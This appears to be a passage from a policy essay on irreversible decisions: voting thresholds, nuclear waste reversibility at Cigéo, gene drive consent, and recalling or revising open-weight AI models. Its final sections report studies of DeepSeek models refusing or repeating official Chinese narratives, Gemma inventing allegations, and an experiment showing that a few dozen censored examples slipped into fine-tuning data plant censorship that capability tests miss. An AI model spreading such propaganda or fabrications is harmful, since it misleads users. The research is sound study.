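The reply is that a simple majority isn't neutral either when only one option is final. Vobruba complains that European leaders treat a vote against further integration as provisional and a vote in favour as permanent. If supporters of an irreversible step have an independent 30% chance of winning each year's vote, they have an 83% chance of winning within five years. One win ends the voting, so opponents have to win every time. A higher threshold corrects for this, but so would limiting how often the step can be proposed.

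That reply works only if the status quo keeps the options open, and for nuclear waste it doesn't. The waste already exists, and most of it sits in pools and sheds at the surface that need guards and repairs for as long as it stays there. If a country requires a two-thirds vote to approve a repository and gets only 60%, the waste remains in storage that nobody intended to be permanent. This benefits people who live near the proposed site at the expense of those who live near the storage buildings.

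Release decisions raise the same difficulty. A developer that withholds a model can normally still publish it later, so there is a case for requiring a supermajority to publish. But if people already depend on another company's open-weight model with worse values, that rule would protect that model's position, even though it would be hard to say that those people had chosen it.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

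The British philosopher of technology David Collingridge preferred to make mistakes less harmful. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described the dilemma of control, now also called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, society has adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Cars are the usual example. A government could have limited them easily in 1900 but could not have foreseen the traffic and the suburbs.

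Better forecasting would help with the early half of the dilemma, but Collingridge did not expect much from it and concentrated on the later half. He argued that because people will make mistakes, they should favour decisions they can correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is easier to correct if its makers can cheaply find out that it was wrong, if the mistake does little damage before they notice, and if they can respond quickly and cheaply.

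Nuclear power does badly by these standards. A large reactor takes many years to build, requires most of its spending before it produces any electricity, and is worth very little if demand turns out lower than expected. Several small plants might cost more per unit of electricity and still be the better choice, because a government could stop after building only some of them.

A provider can respond to a mistake faster and at lower cost in a hosted model than in an open-weight one, because it controls the copies. It is less clear which kind of model makes mistakes easier to find. Anyone can study published weights, so outsiders may discover a badly chosen value that a provider would have missed or kept quiet about.

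### Being able to stop and being able to undo

*Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) builds on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's idea that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society. People running an experiment may find that they should not continue it, and Bergen asks what they need in order to respond. He considers a technology reversible only if society can stop developing and using it and can also undo its undesirable consequences. Germany, for example, has stopped using nuclear power but still has the waste.

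Bergen then applies both conditions to geological disposal, the burial of waste in stable rock behind several engineered barriers. Stopping is harder than it looks because, once a country has chosen a technology, each further investment makes the alternatives less attractive. These investments include test sites and packaging plants, but also regulations, methods of judging risk, and the habit of treating burial as the obvious answer. A country can therefore become committed to geological disposal before it has buried much. In the United States, the commitment goes back to the 1940s and 1950s, when the Atomic Energy Commission and its military predecessors were much more interested in building weapons and reactors than in dealing with the waste.

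Bergen compares two strategies for undoing what has been done. Containment keeps the hazard away from people, while elimination gets rid of it, for example by turning long-lived radioactive substances into shorter-lived ones. Bergen thinks elimination is better where it is possible, but it is not yet possible for high-level waste on any useful scale. He objects that burial makes elimination harder if somebody later works out how to do it, and he concludes that geological disposal is not properly reversible.

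The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, has a less demanding standard. It defines reversibility as the ability in principle to change earlier decisions while a repository is being built and filled, and retrievability as the ability to get waste packages back out. It gives several reasons for wanting both. Later generations might find a use for the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel, or a way to make the waste less harmful. The repository might perform worse than expected, or public attitudes might change.

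But under the Agency's approach both abilities weaken as workers seal the tunnels, and effectively end at final closure, perhaps a century after the first waste goes in. The sociologist Yannick Barthe, whom Bergen cites, points out that the ability to go back would then disappear just as it became more likely to be needed, because new treatments may take more than a century to develop and a leak becomes harder to rule out the further ahead one looks.

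### Cigéo: reversibility in French law

Under a project called Cigéo, France plans to bury its most dangerous waste about 500 metres down in clay near Bure, in the east of the country. An Act of 1991, passed after local protests had stopped earlier exploration, set aside fifteen years for research into deep burial, long-term storage near the surface, and ways of making waste less radioactive. In a second Act, in 2006, parliament chose deep burial and required it to be reversible for at least 100 years.

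Parliament defined what that meant in a third Act, in July 2016. Successive generations must be able either to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reassess earlier choices and change course. They may revisit the design, the pace of construction and the kinds of waste that go in, which could change if France changed its energy policy. They may also take out packages that are already there. The law sets several points at which this can happen:

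- The government decree that authorises Cigéo must fix the period of reversibility, which cannot be shorter than a century.
- Operation begins with a pilot phase. All packages must stay easy to retrieve during it, and Andra, the state agency that runs the project, has to practise retrieving them.
- After the pilot phase the government must put a bill to Parliament on the terms of reversibility before full operation can begin.
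- Every five years Andra has to update its operating plan in consultation with the public.
- Only a further Act of Parliament can authorise final closure.

None of these Acts needs a supermajority. France divides an irreversible choice into smaller ones, made decades apart, each by an ordinary majority. This partly restores the reason Offe gives for the losing side to accept a majority decision. Opponents who lost in 2006 could hope to win the vote after the pilot phase, and their grandchildren could refuse to close the site.

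Some opponents challenged the law on Cigéo before France's Constitutional Council. In October 2023 the Council ruled that when Parliament adopts measures that could seriously and lastingly harm the environment, it must make sure that present choices do not compromise future generations' ability to meet their own needs, and must preserve their freedom of choice. The Council upheld the law because of the safeguards Parliament had built in. The ruling turned an argument in political theory into a constitutional test, at least for the environment.

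In January 2023 Andra applied for permission to build Cigéo, and in 2026 the project is still going through licensing. A public inquiry must precede the authorising decree, and no radioactive waste has gone underground. Thirty-five years after the first Act, France has not taken the step that would be hard to reverse. People can disagree about whether this is prudence or drift, since waste has kept piling up in surface stores.

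### When keeping the way back open is dangerous

Engineers have long objected that a repository designed for retrieval may be less safe. Burial is meant to provide what they call passive safety, which means that the rock and barriers protect people without anyone having to act. A repository kept open for retrieval needs ventilation, pumps and trained staff. Workers can have accidents in it, and thieves might get at the plutonium in spent fuel. If war or economic collapse drove the staff away before they sealed the tunnels, the result could be worse than if the site had been closed early.

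A moral version of this objection is that the generation that used the electricity ought to deal with the waste. Keeping a repository open for a century gives later generations more freedom to choose, but it also leaves them with work and costs they can't refuse, even though they got none of the benefit.

Closing early has its own dangers. Between 1967 and 1978, West German operators put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste into an old salt mine at Asse, with no plan to retrieve them. Water has been seeping into the mine, and a 2013 law requires the operator to retrieve the drums if it can do so safely. The work will be slow and costly because nobody designed the mine for it.

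French law requires Cigéo to be reversible only as far as this is compatible with protecting health, safety and the environment. This seems right for waste, but it means a future majority can reverse the decision only while engineers think it is safe to do so. Hosting a model so that it can be recalled has similar drawbacks. The developer has to keep paying for computers, guarding the weights and answering for what the model does, and if the company fails, its users may lose the model altogether.

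### What carries over to model releases

If a French parliament decides in 2090 to bring some waste back up, it can give the order to the repository's one custodian, Andra or its successor, which will know where every package is. Published weights have no custodian, so a parliament that wanted to change the values in them would have nobody to instruct. The decisions that France spreads over a century would therefore all have to come before publication. A developer that hosted its model before publishing the weights could treat that period as a pilot phase with a review at the end, but it couldn't copy France's later reviews.

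In other respects waste is a harder case than an open-weight model. Radioactive waste stays dangerous whatever people think of it, and they have no practical way to transform it. People who dislike an open-weight model's values can at least retrain or replace their own copies, though they may still have to deal with other people's copies at school or at work. The outvoted minority in Offe's argument had no such remedy against a reactor. It is also unclear who should count as the electorate for a model that anyone in the world can download, a problem that gene drives raise as well.

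The largest difference is who can reverse the decision. Losing a vote is easier to accept when the losers might win the next one, but people outside an AI company don't get a vote. Only the provider can change a hosted model, so someone who objects to its values has no more power over it than over a published one, and arguably less. Offe's argument therefore supports treating hosted models more leniently only where the public has some power over the provider, through regulation or a periodic review in which outsiders can require changes.

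## Gene drives: consent before a release that spreads by itself

A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes to more than half of its offspring, and sometimes to nearly all of them. An ordinary change on one of a pair of chromosomes passes to only half the offspring on average, so it usually stays rare or dies out if it doesn't help its carriers. A gene drive can spread through a wild population even if it does its carriers some harm. Gene drives also occur in nature, but the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier to build new ones. The main hope for them, described in the US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), is to stop mosquitoes and other animals from spreading disease. One kind of drive would make mosquitoes unable to host the malaria parasite, and another would reduce their numbers by making females sterile.

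### How a small release spreads

A CRISPR drive carries the instructions for a molecule that cuts DNA at a specific place. Suppose a mosquito inherits the drive from its father and an ordinary chromosome from its mother. In the cells that will become its eggs or sperm, the molecule cuts the ordinary chromosome, and the cell often repairs the cut by copying from the father's chromosome, including the drive. The mosquito then passes the drive to all its offspring, where the process repeats. But sometimes the cell just rejoins the cut ends, leaving a small mutation. The molecule can no longer cut there, so the chromosome is resistant to the drive.

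Some scientists thought resistance might keep gene drives from invading wild populations. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, tested this with mathematical models. Write *P* for the probability that a cut ends with a new copy of the drive, and *f* for how well carriers reproduce compared with ordinary animals. A rare drive tends to spread if

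*f*(1 + *P*) > 1

For an ordinary gene *P* is 0, so it spreads only if it is useful. If carriers of a drive have a tenth fewer offspring and the drive copies itself half the time, the left side is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The drive then becomes about a third more common with each generation at first, and about 20 times as common in ten generations. Laboratories had typically achieved values of *P* between 0.37 and 0.99.

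A handful of animals can still die out through bad luck, so the researchers also simulated small releases. They added 15 animals with a drive to a wild population of 500, again assuming that the drive reduced fitness by 10%. Even when *P* was only 0.15, on average most of the population ended up permanently altered, carrying either the drive or a resistant mutation it had caused. When *P* was 0.5, releasing ten animals was nearly certain to start an invasion. A mosquito release would need to be larger, because mosquitoes lay so many eggs at once that chance has more effect on which of them leave descendants. The researchers estimate that seven released mosquitoes are equivalent to about one animal in the basic model, so it would take about 70 mosquitoes to match ten animals.

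Another simulation modeled five separate populations of 100 animals each. If one animal moved between them every two generations, a moderately efficient drive was almost sure to reach at least one other population.

These results apply to drives that alter a species. A drive that suppresses one might kill off the local population before any carrier leaves, and the models omit most of the ecology of real places. Still, the results matter for testing. The National Academies had found too little evidence to support releasing gene drives, but had backed highly controlled field trials as part of a step-by-step path out of the laboratory. Noble and colleagues warned that such a trial could itself spread to other populations. If so, gene drive developers can't start small and learn from the result, whereas an AI developer can host a model before publishing its weights. Gene drive developers therefore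 have to obtain any consent they need before the first trial.

A mistaken release might not be reversible. Biologists have proposed reversal drives, which would spread through the same population and overwrite the original change. The National Academies doubted that a reversal drive could fully repair the ecological damage, and *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that the animals would still carry the CRISPR machinery. In one respect, though, a gene drive might be easier to correct than an open-weight model, because a reversal drive would spread by itself, while the developer of a corrected model has to persuade people to install it.

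### Who has a claim to be heard

The National Academies wanted research institutions, funders and regulators to settle from the start how public engagement would affect their decisions. They defined engagement as an exchange of knowledge and preferences among groups that differ in expertise, power and values, which gives those groups less say than a vote would. They distinguished communities living near a release site, stakeholders with a professional or personal interest, and wider publics who have neither connection but may still care.

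The National Academies' case for asking people was partly practical. When health workers in Kenya handed out white bed nets against malaria, many people would not use them because they looked like burial shrouds. People were much more willing to use nets in another colour. The National Academies also gave a moral reason, that people should be able to take part in decisions that affect them. A community that suffers badly from malaria may reasonably accept more uncertainty than outside experts would accept on its behalf.

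It is harder to say how widely to consult. If scientists want to release modified mice on an island to protect its birds, they clearly should ask the islanders. The National Academies found it much less clear whether scientists should also ask people on the next island, tourists, taxpayers who fund the research, or anyone with a religious objection to genetic engineering.

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped invent CRISPR gene drives, has argued that a drive able to cross borders needs the agreement of everyone it may reach. New Zealand's government, for example, plans to eradicate the country's rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and was reportedly considering gene drives. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warned of accidental spread and called for open international discussion. Possums are pests in New Zealand but native to Australia, which protects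 them. If somebody carried a few modified possums across the Tasman Sea, a drive that New Zealand released against its own pests could wipe out possums in Australia too.

Esvelt's view draws on the all-affected principle, under which everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Elections normally give a say to the people of one territory, which works fairly well when most of the effects stay there. Taken literally, the principle includes too many people. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer matters greatly to all four, but none of them should get a vote on it. A better version would count only effects on things people have some claim to, such as their health or the place where they live. A gene drive would probably still qualify, since it changes the animals around people's homes whether or not they agree.

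Robert Goodin, another philosopher, noticed that the principle is also circular. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part in the decision. Goodin concluded that everyone whom any possible decision might affect should take part, which on many questions means almost everybody. For a gene drive in *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main malaria mosquitoes, that would mean at least the hundreds of millions of people in sub-Saharan Africa who live alongside the mosquito.

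### One refusal

Esvelt's condition is more demanding than the all-affected principle because it requires everyone to agree, which gives each person a veto rather than just a say. A veto causes little trouble in medicine, where a doctor can respect one patient's refusal and still treat the next. But nobody can make a self-spreading drive skip a village that refuses, so a single refusal blocks the release for everyone. If 40 countries had to agree and each independently had a 95% chance of doing so, all 40 would agree only about 13% of the time.

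The people who would be harmed by that refusal might live far from those who made it. Malaria kills over 600,000 people a year. Target Malaria (2025), a research consortium that hopes to use gene drives against the disease, cites World Health Organization estimates of 8.1 million cases and about 16,000 deaths in Burkina Faso alone in 2023. Requiring a supermajority of countries instead of all of them would make a veto less likely, but it would also impose the drive on countries that voted against it.

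How much harm a veto does depends on what else is available. Reported malaria deaths in Burkina Faso, which has no gene drive, fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025, from around 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The World Health Organization's estimates of deaths are far higher than the reported figures, and a one-year decline may not last. But a country that refuses a gene drive can still use bed nets and vaccines, so it would be wrong to attribute every malaria death to the veto.

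People who want gene drives have their own reason to wait for consent. Noble and colleagues feared that an unauthorised release would cause a public backlash and delay malaria projects that might save millions of lives.

### Drives that run out

Another way to deal with the veto is to make the drive affect fewer people. Noble, Min and colleagues (2019), in *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, proposed splitting a drive into parts, here called A, B and C, at separate places in the genome. A is the change that people want, and it copies itself only in animals that also carry B. B copies itself only in animals that also carry C. Nothing copies C, so it passes to half the offspring like an ordinary gene.

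C therefore cannot spread. If carrying C reduces an animal's offspring by a tenth, C's share of the population falls to about an eighth of its original level after 20 generations. As C disappears, B stops copying itself and dwindles, and eventually A does too. How far A spreads depends largely on how many animals people release and how many links the chain has.

With a drive like this, a district could decide for itself, and a neighboring district's refusal would not have to stop it. The developers would have limited the decision's reach to roughly the people they could realistically ask. The district could also decide again later, because once the drive had faded, somebody would have to release more animals to maintain the effect, and the residents could refuse.

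But daisy-chain drives may not stay where people release them. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, describes them as theoretical and expected to stay within an area only to some degree. *Modelling daisy quorum drive* (de Haas, Kläy and colleagues, 2024) studies a design meant to reduce this spillover. The drive starts as a daisy chain and later becomes one that spreads only where it is already common, so a few stray animals should not be able to establish it somewhere new.

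Limiting a drive's reach also limits its benefit. Noble and colleagues (2018) conclude that self-spreading drives are best suited to uses like malaria prevention, where the aim is to change every wild population of the species. A health ministry could use daisy-chain drives instead, but it would have to pay for repeated releases, and the poorest districts might go without. Local drives therefore solve the consent problem best for projects such as clearing rats from an island, and help less with malaria, where the case for a far-reaching drive is strongest.

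### Votes, permits and a sudden halt

Disputes over consent have so far mostly concerned modified animals without gene drives. In November 2016, voters in the Florida Keys gave their opinion on a proposed trial of mosquitoes from the British company Oxitec. The mosquitoes were males whose offspring would die young, so the modification would soon disappear once the releases stopped. About 58% of voters across the county were in favour, but about 65% were against in Key Haven, the neighbourhood where the trial was planned.

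Both votes were advisory. The local mosquito control board backed a trial but agreed to hold it outside Key Haven, and Oxitec began releasing mosquitoes in the Keys in 2021. The board could respect both results because these mosquitoes would stay roughly where Oxitec put them. With a self-spreading drive, the board would have had to overrule either the county or the neighbourhood.

In Burkina Faso, the villages and the national government disagreed. Target Malaria had worked there since 2012 and planned to release mosquitoes that mostly father males, again without a gene drive. In July 2025 the national biosafety and environmental agencies and a health ethics committee approved the plan. According to Target Malaria, the communities at the field sites also agreed. On 11 August the team released mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan, about 16,000 according to ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends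 Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025).

A week later the authorities told the team to stop, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the whole project. The biosafety agency that had authorised the release works under the same ministry. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) reports that the government sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes and promised to destroy the remaining samples. A local coalition had campaigned against the release. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes the consortium as the latest of several organisations to come under pressure from the country's military rulers.

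It is hard to say whose answer should have counted. The villagers could agree only for their own village. The government could legally speak for the country, but soldiers who took power in a coup have a weak claim to know what its people want. Target Malaria said it respected the decision and the sovereignty of governments. The government could still stop the trial because the strain would die out without further releases. If the mosquitoes had carried a self-spreading drive, a final decision eleven days after their release would have been too late to stop the spread.

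### An international vote

In Abu Dhabi in October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, considered a proposal from some members for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. The proposers argued in IUCN's *A moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* that gene drives spread changes "with no way to reverse or recall them". They thought judging each project separately was not enough because nobody could reliably predict the effects, and they asked who had the authority to decide. More than 90 organisations supported the moratorium under the slogan *No "Undo Button" for Nature* (Save Our Seeds, 2025). Özcan and colleagues use nearly the same words about open-weight models.

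The moratorium failed by one vote, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*. Members then adopted a policy of judging projects case by case, with 88% in favour. Susan Lieberman of the Wildlife Conservation Society, who voted against the moratorium, argued that a blanket pause would rule out tools that could protect people and wildlife.

The policy includes the principle of free, prior and informed consent for Indigenous peoples and local communities. Grist reported that Indigenous groups had asked for consent to come before anyone considered research applications. According to IUCN (2025), the policy began with a "Citizens' Assembly", which trained for the task, deliberated for a week and made 80 recommendations. Its participants represented 15 IUCN members and were chosen to balance regions and sexes, as well as governments and civil society. This may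 be a sensible way to consult an organisation's members, but it gave a farmer in Souroukoudingan almost no chance of taking part.

Governments decide whether to allow a release, so the vote did not authorise one. Supporters of a moratorium can try again at a later congress. Governments returned to the subject at the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan, which ended on 31 October 2026 with decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The conference is about the closest thing the world has to a body that could consent for everyone a drive might reach. But the National Academies noted that the United States had never joined the convention's protocol on modified organisms.

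Research has continued elsewhere in Africa. In June 2026, scientists at a conference in Arusha backed gene-drive mosquitoes as a promising tool for Tanzania, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

### Weights spread because people want them

An open-weight model resembles a gene drive in that its developer cannot control the copies, which can affect people who never chose to use the model. If a school uses one to mark essays, its pupils' arguments are judged by the standards built into the model.

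But a gene drive spreads when mosquitoes mate, whether or not anybody wants it, while weights spread because people decide to download them. One person can refuse a model without taking it away from anyone else. In this respect, publishing weights is closer to medicine, where each patient can accept or refuse treatment, than to a gene drive, which requires a single decision for everybody. Esvelt's demand for universal agreement therefore doesn't apply to open-weight models.

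Downloading a model shows only the downloader's consent, and the pupils haven't given theirs. But they or their parents can often complain to the school, which chose the model and can replace it. That gives them a local say without requiring the developer to consult people worldwide before release. This answer gets weaker as schools have fewer models to choose from. If nearly all the software they can afford runs on the same model, schools aren't really choosing the model's values, and the pupils' complaint is with the developer.

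A developer could also limit its model's reach, as daisy-chain drives are designed to limit a gene's spread. Restricting who may have the weights is unreliable, as the LLaMA leak showed. Newer models will gradually replace an old one, but the developer cannot control how quickly. The developer has more control over how many contested values it builds in. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard applies policies that its users write, so people in different countries can apply different rules with the same weights.

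That works only up to a point. A general chatbot has to give some answer about immigration even when nobody has told it what position to take, and a neutral answer is also a position. But the fewer such choices a developer makes for everyone, the less it matters that the developer can never ask everyone who will use the model.

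## WizardLM-2 and DeepSeek R1: what can be undone after release

In April 2024 Microsoft tried to take back an open-weight model, WizardLM-2, within hours of publishing it. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia had made it by retraining an open model from Mistral, and had put its weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share code and AI models. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, dates the announcement to Monday, 15 April. A press report on Slashdot gives Tuesday, possibly because it was already Tuesday in China.

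The WizardLM-2 team apologised on 16 April, in a post that Android Authority reproduced. It said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process, so it had "accidentally missed" a compulsory toxicity test. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to check every model for harmful behaviour, such as creating violent or disturbing content, and approve it before publication. The team said it was completing the test quickly.

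But several people had downloaded the weights before Microsoft deleted them, and then uploaded them again to the same two websites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, which had launched the model for its own customers just before Microsoft withdrew it, kept it running and tested its toxicity itself. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so customers could not have known from the name that this was the model Microsoft had withdrawn.

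Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had not yet checked how the model behaved, and it did not say that it had found anything wrong. Option value gives a reason to wait in that situation. If the test was as quick as the team implied, waiting for it would have delayed the release only briefly.

Google had a similar problem in November 2025 with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and supported them with links to news articles that did not exist. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter* reports Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended. Developers could still reach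 the model through Google's programming interface (Android Authority, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*, 2025), and the removal did not affect weights that people had already downloaded. On 21 November Blackburn wrote to Google again, accusing it of failing to respond meaningfully (*Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025).

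Removing Gemma from AI Studio probably still did some good, because few casual users who found it there would install their own copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) agree in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that ending a service can make an open model much less accessible, even though existing copies remain.

A model would be even harder to recall over contested values than over toxic language or false accusations, which nearly everyone recognises as faults. When a model's answers on abortion offend some people, others will like them and keep their copies on purpose.

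### How DeepSeek R1 answers sensitive questions

People who cannot recall a model may still be able to revise it. The best-studied example is R1, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, it often skips the reasoning and either repeats the official position or refuses to answer. When Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked it about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China and that reunification would surely come. They found this behaviour both in the version that people download and run themselves and in DeepSeek's own chatbot.

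The researchers collected about 10,030 English prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. To about 97% of them, R1 gave an official-sounding answer instead of refusing. Because they had selected these prompts for being censored, the researchers also generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. Even on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in famine, it censored two thirds of the questions. When the researchers translated the original prompts, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese but only 61% in Farsi.

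DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of the same prompts. Some of the gap between the two models comes from choosing prompts that R1 was known to censor, but the gap is large enough to suggest that R1's later training introduced much of the censorship.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion by another method when it compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones. The models answered the censorship test's 190 questions in their own words, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives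 as the American models did.

We can't tell from that ratio how often it happened. In December CAISI used a larger set of questions and published scores by language. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, an updated version of R1 agreed with roughly 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese. CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese competitors, and the US Commerce Secretary presented its September findings as proof that American AI dominates. But university researchers have found the same tendency.

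The results also depend on who hosts the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to R1 and several other models. R1's answers differed significantly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but those of a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on sensitive American topics. The Amazon result is hard to reconcile with Naseh and colleagues' finding that the censorship is in the weights, unless Amazon's version differed in some way that users couldn't see.

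DeepSeek's own service also adds controls outside the weights. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent R1 prompts on 646 sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, and sometimes received an error message instead of an answer. Someone running a downloaded copy avoids that filter without retraining the model.

The Chinese state set the outline of these values. Since 2023 it has required AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "socialist core values". *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes a 2024 standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The rules apply to services inside China, but anyone who downloads the weights in Brazil also gets dispositions designed to satisfy them.

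Newer models show the same pattern. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of requests involving claims critical of China. Ten of the nineteen models tested had a gap of less than ten points.

The effect also reaches subjects that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026 CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 places. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that on the ten most sensitive topics, 35% of DeepSeek V3.2's English answers and 75% of its Chinese ones contained substantial amounts of official Chinese rhetoric. A question about human rights in Estonia could produce a statement of Beijing's principles. CEIAS used another AI model to grade the answers and ran each question only once in each language, so the exact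 percentages are uncertain. But anyone revising such a model clearly has to look well beyond Chinese topics such as Tiananmen Square.

### Perplexity's revision

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of R1 named after the year of American independence. Experts first listed about 300 topics on which R1 was likely to censor its answers. Perplexity then assembled 40,000 prompts on those topics in several languages and trained R1 further to answer them fully. eWeek describes how the two models answered a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of Nvidia, the American chip company. R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, including Chinese retaliation against American firms.

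Perplexity tested the resulting model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and other AI models to judge how often it evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". Naseh and colleagues later ran all 10,030 of their prompts through R1 1776 and found no refusals or stock official answers.

So outsiders largely reversed this behaviour within weeks, without DeepSeek's permission. But a model that answers freely can still be wrong. In one reply, R1 1776 misidentified the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests.

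The censorship was also less thoroughly removed than these tests suggested. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 for topics it refused, instead of using a fixed list of questions. The model resisted censorship in its normal form, but refusals in line with Communist Party positions returned when it was compressed, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper computers. People who could afford only cheaper hardware were therefore more likely to get a model with the old values.

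Counting refusals can also miss propaganda that takes the form of an answer. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from what Chinese officials call guidance, which selects and arranges it. They tested models from ten companies, including some models built outside China on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of guidance. Even versions of DeepSeek that outsiders had "uncensored" still gave guided answers. The study was qualitative and does not measure how common the problem is, but it suggests that a developer can remove a model's refusals while much of the outlook behind them remains.

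It is hard to say how many people use R1 and how many use R1 1776. Anyone can run an open model on their own equipment, so no central source has complete data on usage, as Stanford HAI points out. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one copy might serve a hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

According to Ito and Takaguchi, 19 models built in Japan on Chinese ones had about 133,500 downloads in total by August 2025. Alibaba's own Qwen models, on which most of the 19 were based, had about 444 million. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers products for a single country and the second covers the whole world, and because some people download an original to retrain it. Even so, a ratio of more than 3,000 to one suggests that revised versions reach a small share of users.

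### Whether the leanings pass to new models

Developers often build on an existing model for reasons unrelated to politics. A Japanese company may choose Qwen because it is good at Japanese and has a permissive licence. Ito and Takaguchi tested whether building on Qwen also brings in Chinese political leanings. They put 300 questions in Chinese, taken from a Chinese test set for socialist core values, to 25 models and searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer".

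| Models | Share of answers refused or hedged |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese models A and B, built on Qwen | 0% |
| Japanese model C, built on Qwen | 11% |
| Japanese model D, built on Qwen | 35.7% |
| 4 Western models, average | 5.8% |

Many of the test questions ask for help with something dubious, such as using false information to win support for Uyghur independence, so some refusals have nothing to do with Chinese censorship. One of Meta's Llama 2 models scored 21.3%, higher than three of the four Japanese models. The wording of the answers is better evidence of censorship. An answer from Model C, which a Japanese company had retrained, described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China and cited the Chinese constitution.

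All four Japanese models had been trained further on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why two lost the leanings and two kept them. Some Japanese models built on Chinese ones were registered in government-backed projects as "domestic base models", a label that would give a buyer little reason to check.

Another way to build on a model is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. DeepSeek distilled six models from R1, and Naseh and colleagues found that each censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. But Rager and colleagues found censorship in a DeepSeek model that appears to be one of those six. They searched for forbidden topics instead of reusing prompts that R1 had censored, which may explain the disagreement.

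In July 2026 the American company CTGT reported that censorship had not carried over when it distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that was not. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the distilled model answered that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and could not say why the censorship had disappeared. CTGT had built the distilled model for financial work, so its training examples may have included few political answers to copy.

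A further experiment by Naseh and colleagues supports that explanation. They added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 examples meant to teach a small Qwen model to reason. The resulting model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. It performed about as well as before at mathematics and science, so a developer that tested only those skills would not notice the censorship. Whether a new model inherits a political position may therefore depend on whether its developer happened to include a few dozen such examples.

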